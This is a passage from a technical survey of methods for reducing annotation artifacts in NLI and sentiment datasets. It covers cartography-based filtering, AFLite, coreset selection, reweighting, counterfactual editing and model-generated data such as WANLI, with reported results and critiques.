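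variability: σ = √(((p_1 − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²)/E)

The invented examples in the table show the three kinds of example that result.

| Kind of example | Probability of the correct label after each of six passes | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

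An example is "ambiguous" here if the model's predictions for it fluctuate, even if its label is obvious to a person. Most examples in the four mapped datasets are easy to learn.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained separate RoBERTa-large models on three subsets of each dataset: the third with the highest variability, the third that was hardest to learn, and a random third. WinoGrande asks which of two options fills a gap in a sentence, and WSC is an older, smaller test of the same kind. Adversarial SQuAD adds distracting sentences to the passages that QNLI's questions are about.

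| Training data and test | All data (%) | Random third (%) | Hard third (%) | Ambiguous third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, in-distribution | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| SNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MNLI, in-distribution (matched) | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| MNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| QNLI, in-distribution | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
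| QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| WinoGrande, in-distribution | 79.7 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| WinoGrande, WSC | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 |

The ambiguous third beat the random third on every test, and beat the full dataset on every test from another source. On WinoGrande it also beat the third that AFLite selected, which scored 76.8% in-distribution and 86.6% on WSC.

Some of these gains are small. NLI Diagnostics has 1,105 pairs, so the 1.7-point lead over the full SNLI data is about 19 pairs. The SNLI and MNLI figures are also the best of three runs rather than averages. On WSC, the lead over the full data is about seven questions. The QNLI result is more reliable because it uses 5,324 test examples, is averaged over three runs, and shows a 5.6-point lead over the random third.

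Ambiguous examples are not enough on their own. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it did no better than guessing, although it could learn from random samples of similar size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples fixed the problem. The method also saves no computing time at first, because getting the scores requires training a model on the full dataset.

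The hard-to-learn examples include many labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained the model and used the flipped examples to build an error detector whose only input is confidence. In SNLI, it flagged about 15,000 of some 500,000 pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the official labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged pairs. Since the detector flags the pairs with the lowest confidence, all 15,000 would be in the hardest third of the corpus and make up about 8% of that third.

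### Flagged words in the ambiguous subset

Filtering by variability reduces word artifacts even though it does not count words. Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous part of SNLI, balanced its labels, and ran their z-test on it and on a random sample of the same size, about 24% of the corpus. The ambiguous subset had far fewer words above the cut-off than the random sample, even among common words with only a slight skew.

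This could be because classifiers take longer to learn unusual-label examples. A classifier gives the correct label a high probability from the first pass onwards on a word's usual-label examples, so they count as easy and are removed. On the unusual-label examples, that probability starts low and rises only later, so they have high variability and are kept.

The size of the reduction is harder to judge because Gardner and colleagues matched the number of examples in the two sets, but not the number of times each word occurs. If the filter removes most of the pairs that contain some word, its z-score falls even if its label shares stay the same. Comparing average label shares would separate the effect of fewer occurrences from that of a change in label shares.

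Gardner and colleagues see the result as support for the competency assumption, because the subset with fewer artifacts also produced better models. However, the ambiguous pairs are also harder than random ones and probably less repetitive, and either difference could improve a model.

Gardner and colleagues also find it unsatisfying to remove a whole example because of one biased word, since the rest of the example may be useful. Filtering out the strongest artifacts would also remove almost every example containing those words. In SNLI's training data, only 13 pairs containing "nobody" are not labeled as contradictions, so a filter that balanced the labels could keep at most six pairs with each label. A model would then have at most 18 pairs from which to learn what "nobody" means.

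### When choosing hard examples backfires

More recent experiments show that a less biased subset does not always produce a better model. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied coresets, small subsets meant to train a model about as well as the full data. They compared five difficulty scores on eight image datasets and two text datasets. One score, EL2N, measures the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, so examples with the highest scores resemble those in cartography's hard-to-learn region more than those in its ambiguous region.

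They divided each dataset into groups by label and by a known spurious feature, then measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. A model that relies on the feature should do badly on groups where the feature suggests the wrong label. On Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs with misleading backgrounds, selecting the hardest 40% of examples by EL2N gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40%. The table gives the results for BERT on the two text datasets.

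| 40% of the data, selected by | MNLI, worst group (%) | CivilComments, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.5 | 77.4 |
| Highest EL2N (hardest) | 46.0 | 63.0 |
| Lowest EL2N (easiest) | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| EL2N closest to the median | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| A mixture of EL2N levels | 65.6 | 51.7 |
| Random choice with groups as equal as possible | 57.6 | 72.0 |

On both text datasets, models trained on the hardest examples scored about 14 points lower than models trained on a random sample, even though the hardest CivilComments examples were less biased by the researchers' own measure. No way of using EL2N did better than random choice on both datasets. The result in the last row is surprising because that method used the true group of every example, which a filter normally has to guess, and still brought no improvement. Worst-group accuracy is noisier than overall accuracy because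 it depends on a single group, so differences of three to five points are weak evidence, but the losses from choosing the hardest examples are much larger.

To find the reason, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of examples from each group in two image datasets but varied their difficulty. Choosing the hardest examples within each group gave the same or lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random, even though the subsets were equally biased. Difficulty scores are also high for mislabelled examples and for ones too unusual to teach the model much. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several small subsets where choosing the hardest examples had done very badly. For large datasets, Dharmasiri and colleagues still recommend hard examples, as long as the subset is big enough to match a random one in overall accuracy.

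This doesn't contradict the cartography results, since Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training on the ambiguous third worked better than training on the hard third on nearly every test. But it means the choice of score matters, and a builder who doesn't know the artifacts can't check that choice by computing worst-group accuracy.

### Filtering the test set

Le Bras and colleagues also used AFLite to turn SNLI into a harder benchmark. They applied a stricter filter before splitting the data, so both the training and test sets changed. The table shows the results with embeddings from different networks. ESIM is a smaller NLI network that predates BERT.

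| Network behind the filter | RoBERTa (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa's lead (points) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all of SNLI) | 92.6 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 88.1 |
| ESIM | 78.9 | 74.7 | 4.2 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 61.8 | 9.6 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 57.0 | 5.6 | 77.8 |

When the filter used RoBERTa, RoBERTa's score fell by 30 points. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% with a random sample of the same size, 92,000 pairs. Some of the drop comes from weaker cues in the hypotheses, since the score of a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%.

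The human score also fell by 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues estimated it from the five labels that annotators had given each validation pair, so the drop means that pairs people disagree about make up a larger share of the filtered data. One such pair has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its official label is neutral, but many readers would call it an entailment. Removing the pairs a model gets right leaves a higher proportion of questionable labels, as it did in the hard subset of Gururangan and colleagues.

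Filtering data with a model can also bias comparisons against that model. BERT was 9.6 points behind RoBERTa on the data filtered with BERT, but only 4.2 and 5.6 points behind on the other two filtered sets.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, isolated these effects by filtering only the test examples. They adapted AFLite so that its linear classifiers trained only on training examples, and they repeated the filtering with 18 networks on four datasets. All the models they tested had trained on unfiltered data. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest network, a version of DeBERTa.

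The ranking of the models changed with the network used for filtering. Nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained network as the model, and none moved up. Some changes in rank are expected because all the scores on the filtered MNLI and SNLI sets lie between about 35% and 45%, so a few examples can change a model's rank. But random noise would not lower models' ranks specifically when the filter uses the same network as they do.

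In both NLI datasets, filtering with stronger networks left examples with lower annotator agreement. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for these examples and scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers, because accuracy treats a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one.

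Datasets written to fool a model show a similar problem. For the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, people wrote examples to fool RoBERTa-large. When Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on these rounds, most performed at chance, but RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it. Difficulty alone would only lower a model's accuracy to chance, so a score below chance suggests the writers had selected for that model's particular mistakes.

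Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and not using the adversary to measure how hard the new set is. Combining filters based on different networks might make the set fairer, but it would not remove the excess of low-agreement examples. Anyone who filters the training data should compare the resulting models on unfiltered test data, because otherwise a change in score could come from the model, the test or both.

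### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Filtering in effect gives each example a weight of zero or one. Serrano and colleagues allowed any weight from zero upwards, and looked for weights that would make single words uninformative. Let q_i be example i's share of the total weight. For every word and every label, they wanted

(sum of q_i over examples with the word and the label) / (sum of q_i over examples with the word) = 1/|Y|

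This is the competency condition, with weighted shares in place of counts. During training, the loss on example i was multiplied by q_i times the number of examples, so the average weight was 1.

If "nobody" were the only word to balance in SNLI, the 13 pairs with the word that are not labelled contradiction would need two thirds of the total weight of pairs with the word. Each would then count about 364 times as much as one of the 2,368 contradictions. But each pair contains many words, so a weight that corrects the balance for one word can disturb it for another. Serrano and colleagues therefore used numerical optimisation to minimise the sum of squared deviations from the target. They included nearly every word that occurs at least 100 times, a total of 3,866 words in SNLI.

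The table gives the average gap between a feature's label shares and the shares expected if the feature were uninformative. For word pairs, Serrano and colleagues randomly sampled 200 adjacent pairs from each dataset. Balancing these pairs was not part of the optimisation's objective.

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
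| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

The average gap for single words fell by about 70% in QNLI and QQP but only 30% in SNLI, although most of SNLI's strongest artifacts weakened, often dramatically. In MNLI the average gap nearly quadrupled. Serrano and colleagues point out that MNLI already had little imbalance. That explains why reweighting could not help much, but not why the gap grew, since equal weights were also allowed and would have left it unchanged. Either the optimisation stopped at a poor solution, or minimising the squared deviations raised the average absolute gap. They did not train models with the MNLI weights.

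On the other three datasets, they trained RoBERTa-large and LSTMs with the new weights. RoBERTa's validation accuracy changed by only about a point. They did not test the models on a challenge set such as HANS, so their evidence about shortcuts comes from a permutation test of whether a model is more accurate on usual-label examples than on unusual-label ones.

The test used the same examples before and after reweighting, so the p-values can be compared. The table shows them as z-scores, which are roughly proportional to the accuracy gap between the two groups as long as overall accuracy hardly changes. A z-score above 2.33 is significant at the 1% level.

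| Dataset | RoBERTa-large, original weights | RoBERTa-large, new weights | LSTM, original weights | LSTM, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.9 to 12.4 | 7.5 to 7.6 | 19 | 18 |
| QNLI | 1.6 to 2.5 | −0.7 to 0.6 | 16 | 6 |
| QQP | 8.4 to 10.6 | 4.2 to 9.0 | 54 | 59 |

Reweighting helped RoBERTa. On SNLI, its gap shrank by roughly 25% to 40%, and on QNLI the already weak signs of bias disappeared. But strong evidence of bias remained on SNLI and QQP. The LSTM improved greatly on QNLI and hardly at all on SNLI. It got slightly worse on QQP, even though the new weights had greatly reduced the word imbalance there.

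### Why bias remained after reweighting

Serrano and colleagues consider several explanations. One is that RoBERTa's bias came from pretraining. That can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTMs were also biased and had no pretraining; even their word embeddings were learned only from the reweighted training data.

A lack of variety is a more plausible explanation. A heavy weight makes an unusual-label example count more but adds no new information. The network still trains on 2,368 different contradictions with "nobody" and only 13 "nobody" pairs with other labels, which it can memorise. Once it has, the loss on those 13 pairs is close to zero, so multiplying it by several hundred has little effect. Serrano and colleagues cite earlier work by Byrd and Lipton and by Zhai and colleagues on the limits of reweighting, though that work covered fewer kinds of bias or simpler models.

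The unusual-label examples may also be of poor quality. In the case of "favorite", reweighting gives the most weight to the pairs whose quality Serrano and colleagues doubt. If some of these pairs are mislabeled, giving them more weight teaches the model the errors. If unusual-label examples in the test set are mislabeled, even an unbiased model would be less accurate on them, and no change to the training data could close that part of the gap.

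The fourth explanation, which does not fit the figures well, is that the label information survived in word pairs. The average imbalance of word pairs rose in all three datasets, so a model could have learned from the pairs and become biased about their individual words. But the imbalance rose least in QQP, where the LSTM remained most biased, and it also rose in QNLI, where RoBERTa's bias disappeared.

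Unequal weights alone can also produce this kind of imbalance. Suppose a word pair occurs in six examples, two with each of three labels. If one example has 100 times the weight of each of the others, its label gets 96% of the pair's total weight. The heaviest examples tend to have unusual labels, so such a pair would favour an unusual label, whereas the models still leaned towards the usual one. Serrano and colleagues averaged absolute gaps, which do not show the direction of the imbalance. To support their explanation, they would have to show that the pairs still favour the usual labels of their words.

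Counting words in the premise and hypothesis together may also have contributed, since a word can be balanced overall but skewed within the hypotheses.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models, and that solutions may have to change the model or its training. They also argue, as Schwartz and Stanovsky do, that balancing features of every length at once is probably not feasible. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that balancing the labels for each individual word leaves much of the bias in place. If the main cause is a lack of variety among examples that pair a word with its less common label, dataset builders could still reduce the bias by writing more such examples.

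## Removing artifacts by editing and generating examples

People or language models can write new pairs that contain "nobody" but aren't contradictions, which reweighting cannot add. Editing existing examples seems like an efficient way to do this, since changing a few words can turn praise into criticism while keeping the rest of the text. Whether such edits remove an artifact depends largely on how often they change the label.

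### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues analyse an editor who draws random examples from a biased dataset, changes some of the words in each and labels the result. Consider only the edited texts that contain a certain word. Two quantities describe what the editor did to them:

- e is the share of these texts that did not contain the word before the edit
- s, the edit sensitivity, is the share whose label changed

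As in the model of biased collection, there are two labels, the word favours label 1, and r is the rejection probability. Among texts that already had the word, the share with label 1 was 1/(2 − r). Texts without the word were evenly split. Before the edit, the share with label 1 was therefore

q = (1 − e)/(2 − r) + e/2

After the edit, a text has label 1 if it had that label and kept it, or had the other label and changed. The new share is

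p_e = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)]/(2 − r)

Subtracting 1/2 gives the remaining bias:

p_e − 1/2 = r(1 − e)(1 − 2s)/(2(2 − r))

This is zero only if r = 0, e = 1 or s = 1/2 (Proposition 1 of Gardner and colleagues). If r = 0, there was no bias to remove. If e = 1 for every word, the edited texts keep none of their original words, so the edits are no longer local. The only practical option is s = 1/2, where the edits change the label half the time.

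Suppose r = 0.5, e = 0.1, and 1,000 edited texts contain the word. Before the edit, 650 of them had label 1. The last column of the table combines edited and original texts, assuming the word occurs equally often in both groups. Among the original texts that contain the word, the share with label 1 is 0.667.

| Edit sensitivity s | Edited texts with label 1 | p_e | Share in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
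| 0 | 650 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1/2 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 350 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Edits that always change the label reverse the bias, so a classifier trained on those edits alone would learn that the word indicates label 0. Mixing these edits with the originals nearly cancels the bias, while mixing in edits with s = 1/2 leaves half of it in place. Proposition 1 concerns only the edited examples, so its advice to aim for s = 1/2 doesn't apply when edits are added to an existing dataset.

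The result also requires strong independence assumptions. Words must occur independently of each other, and the chance that the label changes must not depend on which words the editor changed. Human editors violate the second assumption because they usually change words to change the label, and this can create an artifact that the original data did not have. Suppose "amazing" starts out balanced (r = 0), and half of the edited reviews that contain it got it from an editor who was turning criticism into praise. Those reviews are all positive, so if the other half are evenly split, 75% of edited reviews with "amazing" are positive, whereas the formula gives 50%.

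Gardner and colleagues concede that no human editing of text can meet these assumptions, and treat the proposition as a guideline. Editors should change the label about half the time, regardless of which words they edit, and the builder should keep measuring the sensitivity and the artifacts as the data come in.

They checked the idea on two existing contrast sets, one of edited questions from BoolQ (yes/no questions about paragraphs) and one of edited film reviews from IMDb. In BoolQ, many words in the original questions were biased towards the answer "yes", but almost all words in the edited questions were within the range expected without bias. The median sensitivity across words was 0.43, and at that value the formula predicts that at most 14% of a word's bias remains. Sensitivity varied widely between words, with a lower mean of 0.35, so the formula predicts that some words would keep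 much more of their bias. As in their analysis of SNLI's ambiguous pairs, some words may also look less biased just because they became rarer.

In IMDb, the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word, and the edited reviews showed no visible improvement. This fits the prediction of a mirror image, in which words that leaned towards praise now lean towards criticism and vice versa, so the overall pattern of deviations looks much the same.

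### Training on originals and their edits

A counterfactually augmented training set combines original examples with minimally edited versions that have a different label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected such data for sentiment analysis and NLI. They had Mechanical Turk workers revise film reviews to fit the opposite label while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or ratings, while others suggested sarcasm by putting words such as "realistic" in quotation marks.

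The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each. An SVM, a simple classifier that adds up word weights, scored 80.0% on original test reviews but 51.0% on revised ones when trained only on originals. When trained only on revisions, it scored 58.3% on originals and 91.2% on revisions. The words that editors left unchanged were evidently associated with different labels in the two sets. For example, "horror" and "romantic" had large weights in classifiers trained on either set alone but not in one trained on both.

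The next table compares about 3,400 original reviews with the same number of reviews in an even mixture of originals and revisions.

| Test data | SVM, originals (%) | SVM, mixture (%) | BERT, originals (%) | BERT, mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Revised IMDb | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter messages | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
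| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Classifiers trained on the mixture scored one or two points lower on the original kind of review and two to six points higher on reviews and messages from other sources. Across five types of classifier and three outside sources, the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is good evidence that edits can improve sentiment classifiers when the number of examples is fixed. It doesn't settle whether the edits are worth the extra work, because each revision took a worker about five minutes and the original reviews already had labels.

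For NLI, workers edited 1,666 SNLI training pairs to fit each of the two other labels, once by changing only the premise and once by changing only the hypothesis, which produced 6,664 new pairs. A hypothesis-only network trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on original pairs but 15.4% on pairs with revised premises. The network doesn't see the premise, so its answer stays the same when the premise is revised. It therefore gets both revisions wrong if it got the original right, and one of the two right if it got the original wrong. Its expected score is (1 − 0.690)/2, or 15.5%, almost exactly what Kaushik and colleagues found.

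Mixing original and edited pairs weakened the cue. A network that saw only the hypothesis scored 44.0% on original pairs after training on the mixture, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Always choosing the most common label scored 34.7%. BERT, given both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on revised premises but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on original pairs. The revised test pairs came from the same editing task as the training data, so the improvement could be specific to that task.

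### No gain on MNLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the same NLI data helps a model on examples from another source. They trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, with 20 runs in each round of training. On MNLI's validation set, training on the original and edited pairs together worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

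The edited set contained less varied language than an ordinary sample. It had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, while the ordinary sample had 60,200 and the originals alone had 21,500. An edit that keeps most of a sentence adds few new sequences. This may explain why each edited pair was worth no more than an ordinary one, despite the weaker hypothesis cue.

One test appends "and false is not true" to MNLI hypotheses, which adds a negation without changing the label. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this test than models trained on the ordinary sample, and even than models trained on the originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also tried the HANS examples where the overlap rules give the wrong answer, but all their models scored below 3%, too low for a comparison. They saw no clear reason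 to collect such edits for training, since earlier research had found that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write one.

### Why narrow edits can strengthen other correlations

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the mixed results to the narrow range of changes editors make. In one example, the premise describes two children eating a pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "eating something" to "drinking something". Every other word in the hypothesis now occurs once with entailment and once with contradiction. This removes artifacts among those words but makes "two" look uninformative, even though changing it to "three" would also change the label. A model trained on such pairs may learn to compare verbs and ignore numbers.

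Critics of the competency assumption would expect this weakness, because balancing a word's labels does not depend on whether the word matters to the task. Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that editing too small a part of the relevant features can lead to a larger error than adding no edits.

They then tested this with real edits from SNLI, sorted by type. "Lexical" edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, "insert" edits only add words, and "resemantic" edits replace short phrases. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, except the baseline, which had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on test edits of each type, averaged over five runs.

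| Training data | Lexical (%) | Insert (%) | Resemantic (%) | Quantifier (%) | Negation (%) | Delete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical or insert edits improved accuracy on the same type of edit and mostly lowered it on the others. The largest loss was 14 points on negation after training on insert edits. Resemantic edits transferred better, probably because replacing a phrase covers many kinds of change. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, where the edits replaced only 683 of 9,427 training examples. There, lexical edits improved accuracy on all five types tested, including a gain of almost 10 points on quantifiers.

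Accuracy on outside data (MNLI) also rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 SNLI pairs. When they increased the amount of data instead, the edited set gave higher accuracy than ordinary SNLI only below about 2,000 examples. The gain on small datasets is therefore consistent with Huang and colleagues finding no gain at 8,300. Edits also helped less with stronger pretraining. They changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

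The edits also strengthened two known artifacts. Among SNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, the share of contradictions was higher in the edited data than in the originals. This may be because "no" was among the words workers most often inserted to turn an entailment into a contradiction, according to word lists published by Kaushik and colleagues. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on the test with "and false is not true", and from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Both drops exceed the variation between runs (up to about five points) and are consistent with the earlier negation result.

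The edited data had a higher share of entailments among pairs with more than 90% word overlap. Joshi and He could not show that this made models worse, because all the models, whether trained with or without the edits, scored below 10% on the non-entailments in HANS.

Edited words do seem to be informative. Joshi and He cite *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, which found that adding noise to the edited parts of a text hurt models more than adding it elsewhere. But it is hard to get enough different edits, so Joshi and He suggest having a language model fill in different parts of a text and paying people only to label the results. For sentiment analysis, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely. The rewrites improved accuracy on other sources more than the minimal edits it compared them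 with, but they still had to stay fairly close to the originals to be useful.

### Generating examples and filtering them by z

A language model can also write whole examples, which costs little per example but risks copying the artifacts in its training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis that fits both. They discouraged it from writing hypotheses that suited a different label, and discarded pairs whose label a RoBERTa-large classifier did not confirm with enough confidence. Then they filtered what remained using the z-statistic, building up the new dataset in batches:

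1. Compute z for every feature in the dataset so far, including length and word overlap.
2. For each label, list a fixed number of features with the highest z.
3. Take a new batch of generated pairs and reject each pair that has a feature on its own label's list.
4. Add the remaining pairs and return to step 1.

If "nobody" is on the list of words associated with contradiction, the filter rejects new contradictions that contain it but accepts entailments and neutral pairs that do. This is the opposite of what a biased annotator does, which is to keep examples that match the bias and discard those that don't.

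The filter rejected about 85% of the pairs from the generator trained on SNLI. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator had learned SNLI's artifacts, and they warn that adding its unfiltered output would strengthen those artifacts. To reduce the number of rejected pairs, they trained the generator further on SNLI pairs that passed the filter, and lowered the probability of the words responsible for the rejections.

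They combined the results with the original data in several ways. The table shows BERT-base trained on the original dataset, on the full original dataset plus filtered new pairs, and on filtered original pairs plus filtered new pairs. The "hard" sets contain only pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. For training, the two SNLI rows use versions of SNLI and the other rows use versions of MNLI.

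| Test | Original data (%) | All originals plus new pairs (%) | Filtered originals plus new pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.5 | 90.7 | 88.1 |
| SNLI, hard | 80.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| MNLI, matched | 84.1 | 85.1 | 83.4 |
| MNLI, matched hard | 75.9 | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| HANS | 54.4 | 62.6 | 67.7 |

Filtering the originals lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI by about two points and brought the largest gains on the hard sets and HANS, as expected if the filter had removed useful shortcuts. The 13-point improvement on HANS is well above the standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.5 points between runs.

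These comparisons do not isolate the filter's effect, because the new datasets are also much larger. SNLI grew from 549,000 pairs to 928,000 or 1.14 million, and MNLI nearly doubled. Every generated pair also passed a check by RoBERTa-large, so some of BERT's improvement may come from learning a stronger model's predictions. The results for larger networks are consistent with this. With all of MNLI plus the new pairs, RoBERTa-large gained only 0.3 points on the matched hard set and ALBERT-xxlarge gained nothing, although both gained nearly three points on HANS.

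### WANLI: model-written pairs with human labels

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used a language model to extend the rare, difficult patterns in MNLI rather than to imitate the whole corpus. They gave people the final say on the labels. The procedure has four stages:

1. Use dataset cartography to find the quarter of MNLI that is most ambiguous for RoBERTa-large. For each example chosen from it, find the four nearest examples with the same label in the network's representations.
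2. Give the five examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and have it write new pairs that follow the same pattern.
3. Keep the half on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most over the course of its training.
4. Have two crowd workers label each pair, with the option to revise or discard it.

In one MNLI example, a 5% chance that a part is free of defects implies a 95% chance that it has one. From the group containing this example, GPT-3 produced a premise in which 1% of seats are vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% are occupied. The finished dataset has 107,885 pairs, and workers revised only 3.5% of them. Liu and colleagues kept revisions small because workers in their pilots often reintroduced familiar NLI artifacts when they had more freedom.

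The table compares RoBERTa-large models trained on MNLI, on MNLI plus the filtered pairs from Wu and colleagues, on MNLI plus WANLI, and on WANLI alone. WNLI is a version of WSC in the NLI format, NQ-NLI comes from question answering, and FEVER-NLI comes from fact-checking. BIG-Bench NLI combines four small reasoning tests.

| Test | MNLI, 393,000 (%) | MNLI plus Wu and colleagues' pairs, 754,000 (%) | MNLI plus WANLI, 496,000 (%) | WANLI, 103,000 (%) |
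|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| HANS | 78.1 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| QNLI | 52.7 | 57.7 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| WNLI | 56.1 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 67.3 |
| NQ-NLI | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 41.1 |
| FEVER-NLI | 68.3 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7 | 66.1 | 70.8 | 85.2 |

Models trained on WANLI were more accurate than models trained on MNLI on all eight tests. WANLI has about a quarter as many examples, so this gain cannot be due to more training data, unlike the improvements that Wu and colleagues found. Adding MNLI to WANLI lowered accuracy on seven of the eight tests, which suggests that the common patterns in MNLI weaken what the model learns from the rarer ones. The filtered pairs from Wu and colleagues raised accuracy on HANS and QNLI but made little difference elsewhere, and accuracy on NLI Diagnostics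 fell by two points. Removing measured correlations from new examples evidently improves general accuracy less than making the examples more varied and difficult.

Liu and colleagues could not afford to test the stages separately, so nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the choice of patterns, the language model or the human labels. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement between the two workers was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disagreements concern real ambiguities, such as whether crime that fell by "almost half" has fallen by half. When workers disagreed about an unrevised pair, Liu and colleagues chose one of their labels at random.

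### Cues in text written by language models

WANLI has weaker artifacts in its hypotheses than MNLI, but it also has new ones in its premises. Liu and colleagues balanced the labels and matched the sizes of the two datasets, then trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. Trained on WANLI's premises alone, it scored 42.9%. MNLI's premises cannot predict the label, because each one comes with hypotheses for all three labels. In WANLI, GPT-3 wrote a new premise for every pair, so the premises could vary with the label too.

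WANLI also contains words that correlate with a label under the z-test. Apart from "not" and "no", most of these words differ from the ones in MNLI, and some, such as "second" and "was", have no obvious connection to any label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the correlations come from the prompts, which used a different heading and different examples for each label. WANLI looks cleaner when measured by the similarity in meaning between premise and hypothesis. This similarity helps to separate the three labels in MNLI, but in WANLI it leaves neutral pairs and contradictions nearly indistinguishable.

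Language models that simply follow the instructions for human writers produce much stronger cues than those writers do. Proebsting and Poliak found this with both BERT and a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words. Trained on SNLI's hypotheses, the Naive Bayes classifier scored 64% on new SNLI hypotheses and 82% on GPT-4's, so most of the cues must be in individual words. One was "There", which indicated entailment. The entailment example in SNLI's instructions also starts with "There", and Proebsting and Poliak think the models may have copied it, since language models often copy features of the examples in their prompts.

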